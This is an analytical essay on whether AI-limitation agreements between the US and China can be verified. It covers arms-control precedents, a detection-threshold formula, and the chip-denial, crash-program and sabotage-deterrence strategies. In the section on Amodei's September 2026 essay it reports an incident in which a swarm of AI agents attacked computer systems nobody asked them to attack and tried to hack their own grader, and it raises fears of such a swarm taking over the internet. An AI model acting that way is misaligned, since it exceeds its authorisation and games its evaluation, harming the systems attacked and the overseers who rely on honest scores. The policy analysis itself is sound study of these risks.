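# The claim that AI agreements with China cannot be verified, and the strategies built on it

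## The three strategies and the claim they share

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and people in government, industry and research disagree about whether the two countries should agree to limit it. Some proposals call for a halt, and others call for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. A common objection to all of them is that no one could verify such an agreement, so each country would have to take the other's word, which neither will do.

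Three American strategies for the AI competition rest partly on the claim that AI agreements with China cannot be verified. The first would keep democracies ahead of China, largely by denying Chinese companies advanced chips. The second would have the US government race to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) through a crash program like the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. The third would deter either country from seeking AI dominance by making clear that its rivals would sabotage the attempt.

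### What it takes to train a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. To train one, engineers run vast amounts of data through a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers, and change those numbers little by little until the output improves. This takes many thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. People in the field call the chips and their processing power "compute". In *2028* (2026), its policy paper on competition with China, the AI company Anthropic also lists talent, data, algorithms, energy and capital as requirements but puts compute first, saying the others are of little use without enough of it.

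An outsider can see some of this. Data centers are big buildings with conspicuous cooling equipment and power lines, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says satellites can easily find undeclared ones. Their electricity demand is even harder to hide. *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, expects the largest future training sites to draw 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity consumption.

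Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments might be able to count them at the factory and track them afterwards. But satellites can't count chips inside a building, and a data center training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Researchers also leave traces, such as papers, conference trips and job changes, though their government can tell them to stop these activities.

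Algorithms leave almost no trace. Aschenbrenner thinks they contribute at least half of AI progress, and that one person could explain the crucial recipe to another in an hour's call. Hendrycks and colleagues put more weight on compute, citing a correlation of over 95% between the compute that goes into a model and its score on standard tests. The more progress comes from ideas, the harder it is to verify an agreement by counting buildings and chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt, warns in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that rival projects are probably easy to see now because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

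### Why a state might want a limit, and why it might fear one

The main benefit of a limit is more time to develop methods for controlling AI. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued ahead of the September 2026 meeting between the two governments that these methods are falling behind the technology and need more time, rather than more chips, energy or money. A government has reason to worry about the other country's laboratories as well as its own. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and everyone's security if it loses control.

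Many strategists fear coming second because they expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the leader. They also expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, so a lead of months could grow instead of shrinking. Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law scholar who oppose the race, grant that its winner might gain unassailable military dominance and that the loser of a later war might face annihilation. An agreed limit also carries a risk even if nobody cheats, because inspectors who can confirm what a laboratory is doing may learn how it does it.

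The United States may not need China's consent to slow down. The essay *America First* raises the possibility that the country could control the pace of AI alone, arguing that no other country can produce a frontier model. The case for a mutual limit assumes that China would otherwise catch up with the United States or overtake it.

Suppose that it would, and that each government must choose between holding back and racing without seeing the other's choice. If both hold back, both gain time and neither pulls ahead. If both race, they may stay roughly level, but the risk of an accident or a war rises for everyone. If one races while the other keeps its promise, the one that races may gain a decisive advantage. No government wants to keep its promise while the other races. The dispute is over which outcome a government would like best, and game theorists have a name for each answer.

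| A government's ranking | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Race while the rival holds back | Both hold back |
| Second | Both hold back | Race while the rival holds back |
| Third | Both race | Both race |
| Worst | Hold back while the rival races | Hold back while the rival races |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Proof that the rival is behaving changes nothing by itself; it helps only if the discovery of cheating would bring a response that wipes out the gain. In a trust dilemma, a government wants to race only if it expects the other to. There, reassurance is enough, and verification can supply it. (How likely detection has to be depends in both cases on what a cheat stands to gain.)

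In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue from the assumptions behind the race that superintelligence is a trust dilemma. If the technology could overpower any army, rivals would have reason to attack before anyone finished it, and losing control of it would be ruinous for the state that built it. So a well-informed government should prefer mutual restraint even to a race it expects to lead.

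The argument is good, but it depends on governments believing in those dangers. An official who trusts their own country's engineers and doubts that the rival would strike still faces the prisoner's dilemma. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a similar situation in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, saying that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would make rational sense for both to keep pushing. *Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a bleaker version in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but race anyway because each fears the other will get it first.

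### Verification, espionage and enforcement

Verification is the gathering of evidence, by agreed or tolerated methods, on whether a party is keeping an agreement. States have two main ways to do it. National technical means are a state's own ways of watching another from outside, such as satellites and signals interception. Negotiated inspection is the examination of sites, records or hardware with the inspected state's consent.

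When the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on strategic nuclear arms in 1972, they relied on satellites and other "national technical means" to verify compliance, and each promised not to interfere with the other's. Soviet leaders had long refused to admit foreign inspectors, whom they regarded as spies. Satellites could count missile silos reasonably well because silos are large and do not move.

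The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was harder to verify. It abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and this time the two governments agreed to on-site inspection. American inspectors were stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, to check what left it. This was necessary because the factory also made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant in Utah. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

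Much as with the factory at Votkinsk, satellites can find a data center, but somebody needs access to the hardware or its records to learn what the chips are doing. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes how negotiated inspection might work. Inspectors would work alongside laboratory and data-center staff, question employees and examine the equipment by hand. The article predicts that secret training runs would then become extremely difficult. No rival powers have yet tried such a scheme.

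Espionage is secret collection without the other state's consent, by human agents or by breaking into computers. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish it from verification, describing espionage as something a state does alone and verification as something states do together. Satellites fall between the two, since a state operates them alone but the other side tolerates them. A government can openly present an inspector's report, but it may lose a spy by publishing what the spy found.

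Enforcement is what other states do to a violator once they know of the violation. It can lag far behind detection, as it did under the INF Treaty. In 2014 the US government publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials were convinced of the breach but found no way to reverse it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 with the dispute unresolved.

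Breakout means leaving or cheating on an agreement and reaching a decisive advantage before others can respond. Even flawless detection is of little use if the cheater has won by the time anyone acts on it. Aschenbrenner thinks AI differs in this respect from the arms control of the 1980s. Both superpowers then kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would not have overturned the balance, whereas he believes a few months' lead in AI could.

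### The three strategies

**Keeping democracies ahead.** Amodei proposed an early version of this strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, calling it an "entente". Tegmark attacks the idea under that name in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China would go best from that position. A variant of the verification claim appears in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where Amodei writes that he cannot see how to persuade authoritarian countries to stop, given how valuable AI is and the lack of "any meaningful enforcement mechanism".

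**A government crash program.** Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* popularized this idea in June 2024. In the chapter *The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running a superintelligence effort, with the leading laboratories merged into it and the core researchers in a secure location. He offers this mainly as a forecast, though he also calls it the only sane option. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Like Amodei, Aschenbrenner wants democracies to lead, but he does not trust private companies to hold that lead. His version of the shared claim is that a safety treaty is "fanciful" because breakout is "too easy".

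**Deterrence by sabotage.** In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that made a bid for AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by quietly corrupting a training run or, at the extreme, by bombing the data center. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats MAIM as an alternative to racing, because the threat slows both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues use the claim about verification to reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that without verification mechanisms, even a treaty would be "toothless". But they later recommend inspections to keep deterrence stable, so they cannot think that verification is impossible in principle.

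Amodei doubts enforcement, Aschenbrenner worries about breakout, and Hendrycks and his coauthors say that verification mechanisms do not exist. "It can't be verified" summarizes these objections loosely, and better inspection would address some of them more fully than others.

The question for each strategy is how much it depends on the claim. The claim could be a necessary premise, in which case the strategy fails if verification turns out to work. It could be one reason among several, so that working verification would weaken the case without ending it. Or it could be a conclusion that people draw from other beliefs. Someone who is already sure that a few months' lead decides everything, and that the other government will cheat if it can, will distrust any treaty, and better inspection is unlikely to change that person's mind.

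## What "unverifiable" means and how much detection a deal needs

People who call an AI agreement unverifiable may mean any of five things: nobody could detect a violation, detection would come too late, nobody would punish the violator, inspectors would learn secrets no state will give up, or the tools would not be ready in time. All five problems have obstructed arms control before. Each has its own remedy, and a government that solves one may still face the others.

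### Five problems and five cases

The terms that ended the 1991 Gulf War required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it concealed most of its biological program for years. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the discovery to luck, since it came about because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. The United States had just beaten Iraq in a war and was keeping it under sanctions, so it could punish a violation, but it lacked evidence of one.

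Between the world wars, countries had no need to hide their airliners and aircraft factories, and other governments could see them. But the factories could soon switch to making warplanes, and mechanics could turn an airliner into a bomber. Inspectors could have confirmed that a plane was civilian, but not that it would stay civilian once a war began. The great powers never agreed to limit air forces. They did limit battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open, and so left other countries time to respond.

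The United States detected Russia's violation of the INF Treaty but could not stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) records American complaints from 2013 onward and later press reports that Russia was deploying the missile. Regular on-site inspection had ended in 2001, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), so the United States detected the violation without it. The United States could have responded by leaving other arms agreements too, but the Congressional Research Service notes that several analysts thought this would hurt the United States by freeing Russia's nuclear forces from all limits.

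The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that Washington typically avoids acting on violations to protect the arms control process. Research on AI agreements has paid less attention to how to respond to violations than to how to detect them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, stops at detection and does not specify a response.

In the early 1930s, Britain feared that arms inspectors would expose its military weakness, though it had no violation to hide. Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and Britain and France thought the system had worked. But when diplomats discussed inspecting every country, the Admiralty objected that foreigners would learn how far its stocks of war material had dwindled. France relied on a British promise to defend it against Germany, and British ministers feared that France would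 stop believing the promise if it saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

Sometimes a deal has to wait for the tools to verify it. Talks on freezing American and Soviet strategic nuclear forces failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman credit the success of similar talks in 1972 to better satellites. The superpowers had eight years to wait, but people who expect superintelligence soon doubt that there is that much time to develop the tools for an AI agreement.

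### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a government is deciding whether to cheat. Let G be what it gains, compared with keeping the agreement, if nobody catches it in time. Let L be what it loses, again compared with keeping the agreement, if somebody does. If p is the probability of timely detection, the expected value of cheating is

(1 − p)G − pL

Cheating does not pay when this is zero or less, which means that pL must be at least (1 − p)G. Adding pG to both sides gives p(G + L) ≥ G, and so

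p ≥ G / (G + L)

The units don't matter, only the ratio of G to L.

| Situation | G | L | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Heavier penalty | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Much larger prize | 99 | 6 | 94% |
| Prize that seems to decide everything | 999 | 6 | 99.4% |
| Prize that would ruin the winner | below 0 | any | none |

The temptation to cheat is the same in the first two rows, but a heavier penalty cuts the required detection from 90% to 60%. So a government that doubts its inspectors can try to increase the penalty for cheating.

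Someone who believes in a decisive advantage will require near-certain detection, which no inspectorate can promise. Two people can therefore agree about what satellites and inspectors would see and still disagree about whether a treaty is verifiable, because they assume different values of G.

There are reasons to doubt the very high values of G. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even highly advanced AI would not allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defense against one, so a country with a huge lead in AI still could not safely invade it. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. Deterrence therefore depends on how large the potential cheater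 believes G to be.

L may also rise with G. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a pause between two rival AI powers in which a country caught cheating falls back into an open race. In Gan's worked example, G is 0.7 and L is 1.5, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The inputs are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of the two most important ones, the value of surviving and the value of strategic control.

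The structure of the model is more informative than the 32%. A country that keeps the agreement still expects half of the control that AI will eventually confer, so when that control is worth more, so is compliance. In Gan's formulas, as the value of control grows without limit, the required chance of detection levels off at 70%. If a country that complies expects only a tenth of the control, the required chance levels off at 96%. A government that thinks it will lose any fair competition is therefore much harder to deter than an equal.

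Fear of losing control of the technology lowers G. In Gan's example a country that advances alone runs a 20% risk of catastrophe. If that risk rises above 34% and nothing else changes, G turns negative, and the country would not cheat even if it were certain to get away with it. Its leaders would have to believe the number, though. They might also tell themselves that secret cheating is safer than open racing, since a cheater whose rival is standing still can take its time. (Gan puts the risk at 40% when both race.)

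The same fear can weaken enforcement. Gan's penalty works only if the honest country would rather restart its program than wait, and a country that cares enough about survival may prefer to wait. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the threat to restart stops being credible once survival is worth more than three times what the example assumes, but cheating remains attractive until survival is worth eight times as much. Between those two values, a government could catch the cheat and do nothing, unless it had another penalty.

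Deterring a calculating rival also requires a lower chance of detection than stopping a reckless one. At Gan's 32% detection threshold, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of getting away with it. Governments that worry about miscalculation will want a much higher chance of detection than the formula requires.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that a rational cheater will attack the weakest part of a verification system, so the system's chance of detecting cheating (p) is roughly that of its weakest part, not its best instrument. The cheater can also spend money to weaken that part further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification because the rewards look so large. A large gain from cheating (G) therefore raises the p that a deal needs and gives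 the cheater a reason to lower the p it achieves.

### Detection has to come in time

Only timely detection counts toward p, meaning that the time it takes to notice a violation and then respond must be shorter than the breakout time. If inspectors need four months to find a hidden training run and the other government needs three to restart its laboratories, a cheater that can break out in six months succeeds even if detection was certain.

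Breakout time can shrink even if both countries comply. In Gan's main scenario, the follower starts six months behind, and both countries stop improving their AI but keep acquiring chips, with total compute doubling every six months. A follower that cheated on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore catch it in time at the start of the pause, but too late a year later.

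Faster detection costs more, and eventually the cost exceeds what the agreement is worth to the parties. In the example, this happens after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Rivals that are more alike have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Growth in compute drives these results, so a pause that also limited new chips should last longer.

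But a follower that catches up does not necessarily win. In one scenario in Gan's simulation, the leader waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats from the first day. The follower overtakes the leader, then slows down because it has nobody left to copy, and the leader still reaches the most advanced level first. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can do something irreversible during its temporary lead.

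*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concedes that agreements based only on verification would become unstable if states believed that a short breach could bring a decisive advantage. It suggests that agreements enforced by the hardware itself might hold up better.

### Why a state may refuse inspection

Weapons are expensive, so two rivals would both be better off keeping the same balance of power with fewer of them, yet they rarely agree to do so. Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle is what else inspectors would see while checking for cheating. The usual explanation is that each rival fears the other will cheat in secret, but a government can remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

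In their model, a deal requires monitoring that reveals enough for a state to expect to be caught cheating, but not so much about the state's defenses that the other side would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal. These requirements set a minimum and a maximum level of openness. If the minimum is lower than the maximum, any level between them will support an agreement. If it is higher, no inspection system can meet both requirements, and the two governments arm themselves even if both would prefer restraint.

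Iraq's later dealings with inspectors fit this account. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive visits. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programs also handled his personal security. The United States was backing plots against the regime, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it looks.

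Better design can ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. In the first INF negotiations, the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realized it did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right. The final treaty allowed much narrower access. At Votkinsk, the Americans planned to use a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

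Coe and Vaynman prove that when openness carries no military risk, some level of monitoring short of perfection will always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. They say this holds even if one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. Their argument compares a deal under near-perfect monitoring with no deal, and it only appears to contradict the timing condition because it assumes that the honest side would respond equally fast in either case. An AI pause might satisfy this assumption if it left laboratories and chips in place, but not if it broke up research teams or destroyed chips.

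Vaynman has since applied the argument to AI in a chapter written with Tristan Volpe for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies enforce standards that make military systems recognizable, rather than limit AI itself.

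This pessimism applies more to limits on military uses than to limits on the largest training runs. Such runs need big, conspicuous data centers. Civilian companies control most of these, and by Coe and Vaynman's own criteria they are less dangerous to open to inspectors than military bases. But the same chips may also hold trade secrets, military work and the models themselves, so inspectors would need a tool like the missile sensor, which checked one thing and revealed little else.

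### The American standard of effective verification

The United States has never made certainty a condition of arms control. No treaty is "100% verifiable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch lesser violations that called for a political response. The Congressional Research Service finds that the two standards were quite similar in practice.

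Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, explained the standard in a December 1987 speech that is filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide an INF missile. But it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the Americans noticing, and without those things the missiles would have little military value.

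This is a demanding standard. An American statute, *§ 2577. Verification of compliance*, requires the secretary of state to assume, when judging a proposal, that the other side could use every method of concealment the agreement does not expressly prohibit. Skeptics also have a fair point that weak verification can be harmful. A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) warned that a government with false confidence in a treaty may neglect its other defenses, and that undetectable cheating encourages more cheating.

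An imperfect treaty may still be better than none. General Kevin Chilton told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that without New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty with Russia, the United States would have neither limits on Russian forces nor insight into them (*The New START Treaty*, 2010). In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Wagman, a former financial-crime regulator, takes a similar view of AI. Wagman calls perfect verification impossible and would aim to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice.

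Nitze's reasoning applies only partly to AI. A hidden missile was of little use without visible tests and bases, whereas a hidden AI system could do valuable research inside the building where engineers trained it. It would still need a lot of chips, so effective verification of an AI agreement means finding any hidden stock of chips large enough to matter before its owner can benefit from it. The size that matters depends on how much developers can do with fewer chips as algorithms improve.

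### The case against relying on inspection alone

One American study is harder for supporters of inspection to answer. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) advised the State Department on how to keep atomic energy from leading to atomic war. They first tried to design an inspection system, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone offered no prospect of security.

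Peaceful and military atomic programs use much the same materials and plants, so inspectors would have to work out what each government intended. The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report cites an estimate that a single uranium-enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would check people as well as instruments. They would pry into industrial secrets and cause resentment, and few good scientists would want such a dreary job. The technology would also keep changing, and inspectors can't look for a device if they have never heard of the principle behind it. The report describes national rivalry as the worst problem, because each government's suspicion of the others would give it a reason to cheat first.

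Much of this applies to AI, where permitted and forbidden work can run on the same chips and the methods change every few months. Yet *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority rather than an American race. The authority would carry out all the dangerous work itself, from mining uranium to running the plants, and leave safer activities to individual countries under license. The report expected the American monopoly to erode within five to twenty years whatever the United States did.

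Inspection remained a vital part of the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, and international ownership would make it much easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, then anyone else's mine is a violation, whatever its owner says the uranium is for. The report calls this a "red light". It also requires warnings early enough for other nations to act. A country could still seize the Authority's plants on its territory, but that would be an unmistakable warning, and other countries could take over the plants on theirs.

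Nobody knows whether international ownership would have worked. The United States proposed a version of it, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it and tested a bomb in 1949. International ownership asks a government to give up far more than inspection does, so a state that refuses inspectors is unlikely to accept it. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report may also have been too pessimistic about inspection. Coe and Vaynman point out that reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow to produce bomb material, which makes them comparatively easy to monitor.

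An AI agreement could make unregistered activity itself the warning sign, without requiring international ownership. It could allow large training runs only at registered sites, so that any large unregistered cluster of chips would be a violation regardless of its purpose. Inspectors would then only have to find the chips outside registered sites, though they would still have to establish what the chips inside those sites were being used for.

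## Keeping democracies ahead in AI

Dario Amodei has argued since 2024 that democracies must stay ahead of China in AI. Since September 2026 he has also argued that AI companies must slow down. The two positions are compatible as long as the time lost to the slowdown is less than the lead. To slow down further, the United States would need China to slow down too, and Amodei's argument would then depend on whether anyone can verify and enforce an agreement.

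### The argument in five premises

The strategy that Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* does not require an agreement to limit AI at any stage. An "entente" would use AI to gain military superiority and would share its benefits with countries that supported the entente. Adversaries, cut off from advanced chips, would become increasingly isolated until accepting the same bargain was better for them than continuing to compete.

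Together with Anthropic's later papers, the essay yields an argument with five premises:

1. AI will soon be the main source of a country's military and economic power.
2. The Chinese Communist Party would use a lead in AI to repress people at home and dominate countries abroad.
3. China will keep developing AI at full speed even if democracies slow down.
4. China can't build the most capable models without chips and chipmaking equipment that democracies control.
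5. Denying China that hardware would give democracies a lead long enough to be useful.

Only the premise that China will keep going depends much on verification, because an agreement that both sides trusted could lead China to stop. The other premises are claims about technology, economics and the Chinese government.

The claim about power rests largely on analogy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a data center that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with ten million assigned to military strategy, ten million to making drones and so on. He suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Three years is longer than the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic thinks possible, and the analogy doesn't show how much advantage a one-year lead would give.

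The claim about repression has more evidence behind it. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how far they could go, and that AI may remove this limit. It cites the facial recognition systems Chinese security agencies have used in Xinjiang. It also notes that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

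### Export controls as a source of lead time

The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced chips to China. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and some commentators concluded that the restrictions had failed. But Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which ChinaTalk quotes, called the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He argued that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips to build, so China would have it in the next few years only if it could get that many. He conceded to ChinaTalk that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones able to build models at or near the frontier.

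Anthropic has repeated the argument to Congress. In testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) said that, of the factors the United States can control, access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most important in whether China closes the gap. The United States can do little about China's talented researchers, plentiful data and cheap energy.

Chinese executives agree that the chip shortage hurts their companies. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Liang has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power as they otherwise would to get the same results. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as the American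 company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

Yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the gap at several months or more, and Anthropic's estimate is similar. Anthropic blames three loopholes. Smugglers bring chips into China, and federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, which is legal because American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. They also use distillation, training their own models on the outputs of better ones. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs from American models.

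The lead of 12 to 24 months is therefore a forecast of what stricter controls would achieve. Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at the range, but a rough calculation makes it plausible. It cites a study that found the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector under stricter controls. If computing power doubles every six months, an elevenfold advantage equals about 21 months of growth. The calculation assumes that both countries' computing power grows at the same rate and that nothing else determines how good a model is. Algorithms that leaked to China, or successful distillation, would shorten the lead.

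The plan goes beyond controls. In a January 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, Amodei (2025) also urged the incoming Trump administration to support AI development at home.

### Enforcement first, then verification

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei explained why he expected China to keep developing AI. According to Puel's (2026) summary in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would continue if democracies held back.

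The obstacles he named, the value of AI and the lack of enforcement, have nothing to do with whether anyone could see cheating. Suppose that inspectors caught every violation but nobody did anything about it. A cheater would keep its gain whether or not it was caught. In the formula for the value of cheating, (1 − p)G − pL, the loss L would then equal −G, and the whole expression would come to

(1 − p)G + pG = G

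The chance of detection, p, drops out. If Amodei was right about enforcement, better inspection would not have helped.

Amodei's own strategy suggests a possible penalty, though. If China needs foreign chips as badly as he thinks, other countries could threaten to cut off its supply for breaking an agreement. But that threat works only while China is getting chips, and he wants democracies to stop supplying them in any case. Democracies could instead offer chips as a reward for compliance. The coalition he described in June 2026 would share chips with any country that met its standards, but one of those standards is to reject AI-powered repression, so Beijing would have to change how it governs as well as how it develops AI.

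Within weeks of the January essay, Amodei was treating the missing safeguards as conditions for an agreement. In a February 2026 interview with *The New York Times*, he was open to a slowdown if both sides could enforce and verify it. Anthropic's 2026 report on recursive self-improvement similarly made stopping conditional on each laboratory being able to verify that the others had stopped too. People who would accept an agreement under certain conditions have a reason to work on inspection methods, which they would lack if they thought an agreement was impossible.

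The larger change came in September, when Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

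He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

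The third step comes with a warning to take "the challenges of verifying compliance" seriously. Amodei was now naming verification as the obstacle, whereas in January he had named enforcement. Enforcement depends on verification, because a state can't punish a breach it can't detect. But solving the verification problem would still leave open who would punish a violator and how.

Amodei had come to think that the danger was greater and closer, and a danger that both governments recognize makes cheating less attractive to both. Nothing in the September essay suggests that a new way of monitoring Chinese laboratories prompted his change of position. The next day he told CBS that bioterrorism was in no government's interest and that the United States should talk to China about a "speed limit" for AI, as Fox News reported in *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026). His model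 was the arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, which negotiated despite their hostility because each thought there were too many missiles.

The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), describes the third step as pursuing coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down, but he still rejects a pause.

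### Embedded evaluators

A promise to pace AI development mostly covers what a company does before releasing a model: how fast it lets capabilities grow, how long it works on safety and how much of its research it hands over to AI. Outsiders who see only finished products can't check any of this, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the "key step" in making such promises verifiable.

The evaluators would come from an independent organization such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and would stay at the company and see what employees see. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help judge whether its training methods are sound. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

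Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. By November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators, and a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) identifies a weakness in the banking comparison. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. An evaluator whom a company has invited in has no such power, so Amodei's first step provides verification without enforcement. Part 2 partly answers this objection by proposing legislation that would cover embedded evaluators, testing and audits, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Until Congress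 passes legislation like this, an evaluator can report a broken promise but can do little else about it.

Evaluators inside American companies also reveal nothing about what Chinese companies are doing, but they could still help with an international agreement. American companies and evaluators would learn how to run such a system, and China would have some evidence that American companies were keeping their word. Beijing might not believe an American nonprofit, though, and might insist on sending its own evaluators.

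At that point the method would conflict with the rest of the strategy, because a person with an employee's access to a training program would see the algorithms that Anthropic most wants to keep from China. Chinese laboratories would have the same worry about American visitors. Access would have to be much narrower for foreign inspectors than for METR. Evaluators of any nationality can also watch only the laboratories that admit them, so a secret project would have to be detected some other way, probably through its chips or electricity use.

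### How much delay a lead can buy

Without an agreement, Amodei would let American companies slow down, but the slowdown would be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian countries (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slow down by more than that, Chinese projects that are not slowing down will pull ahead.

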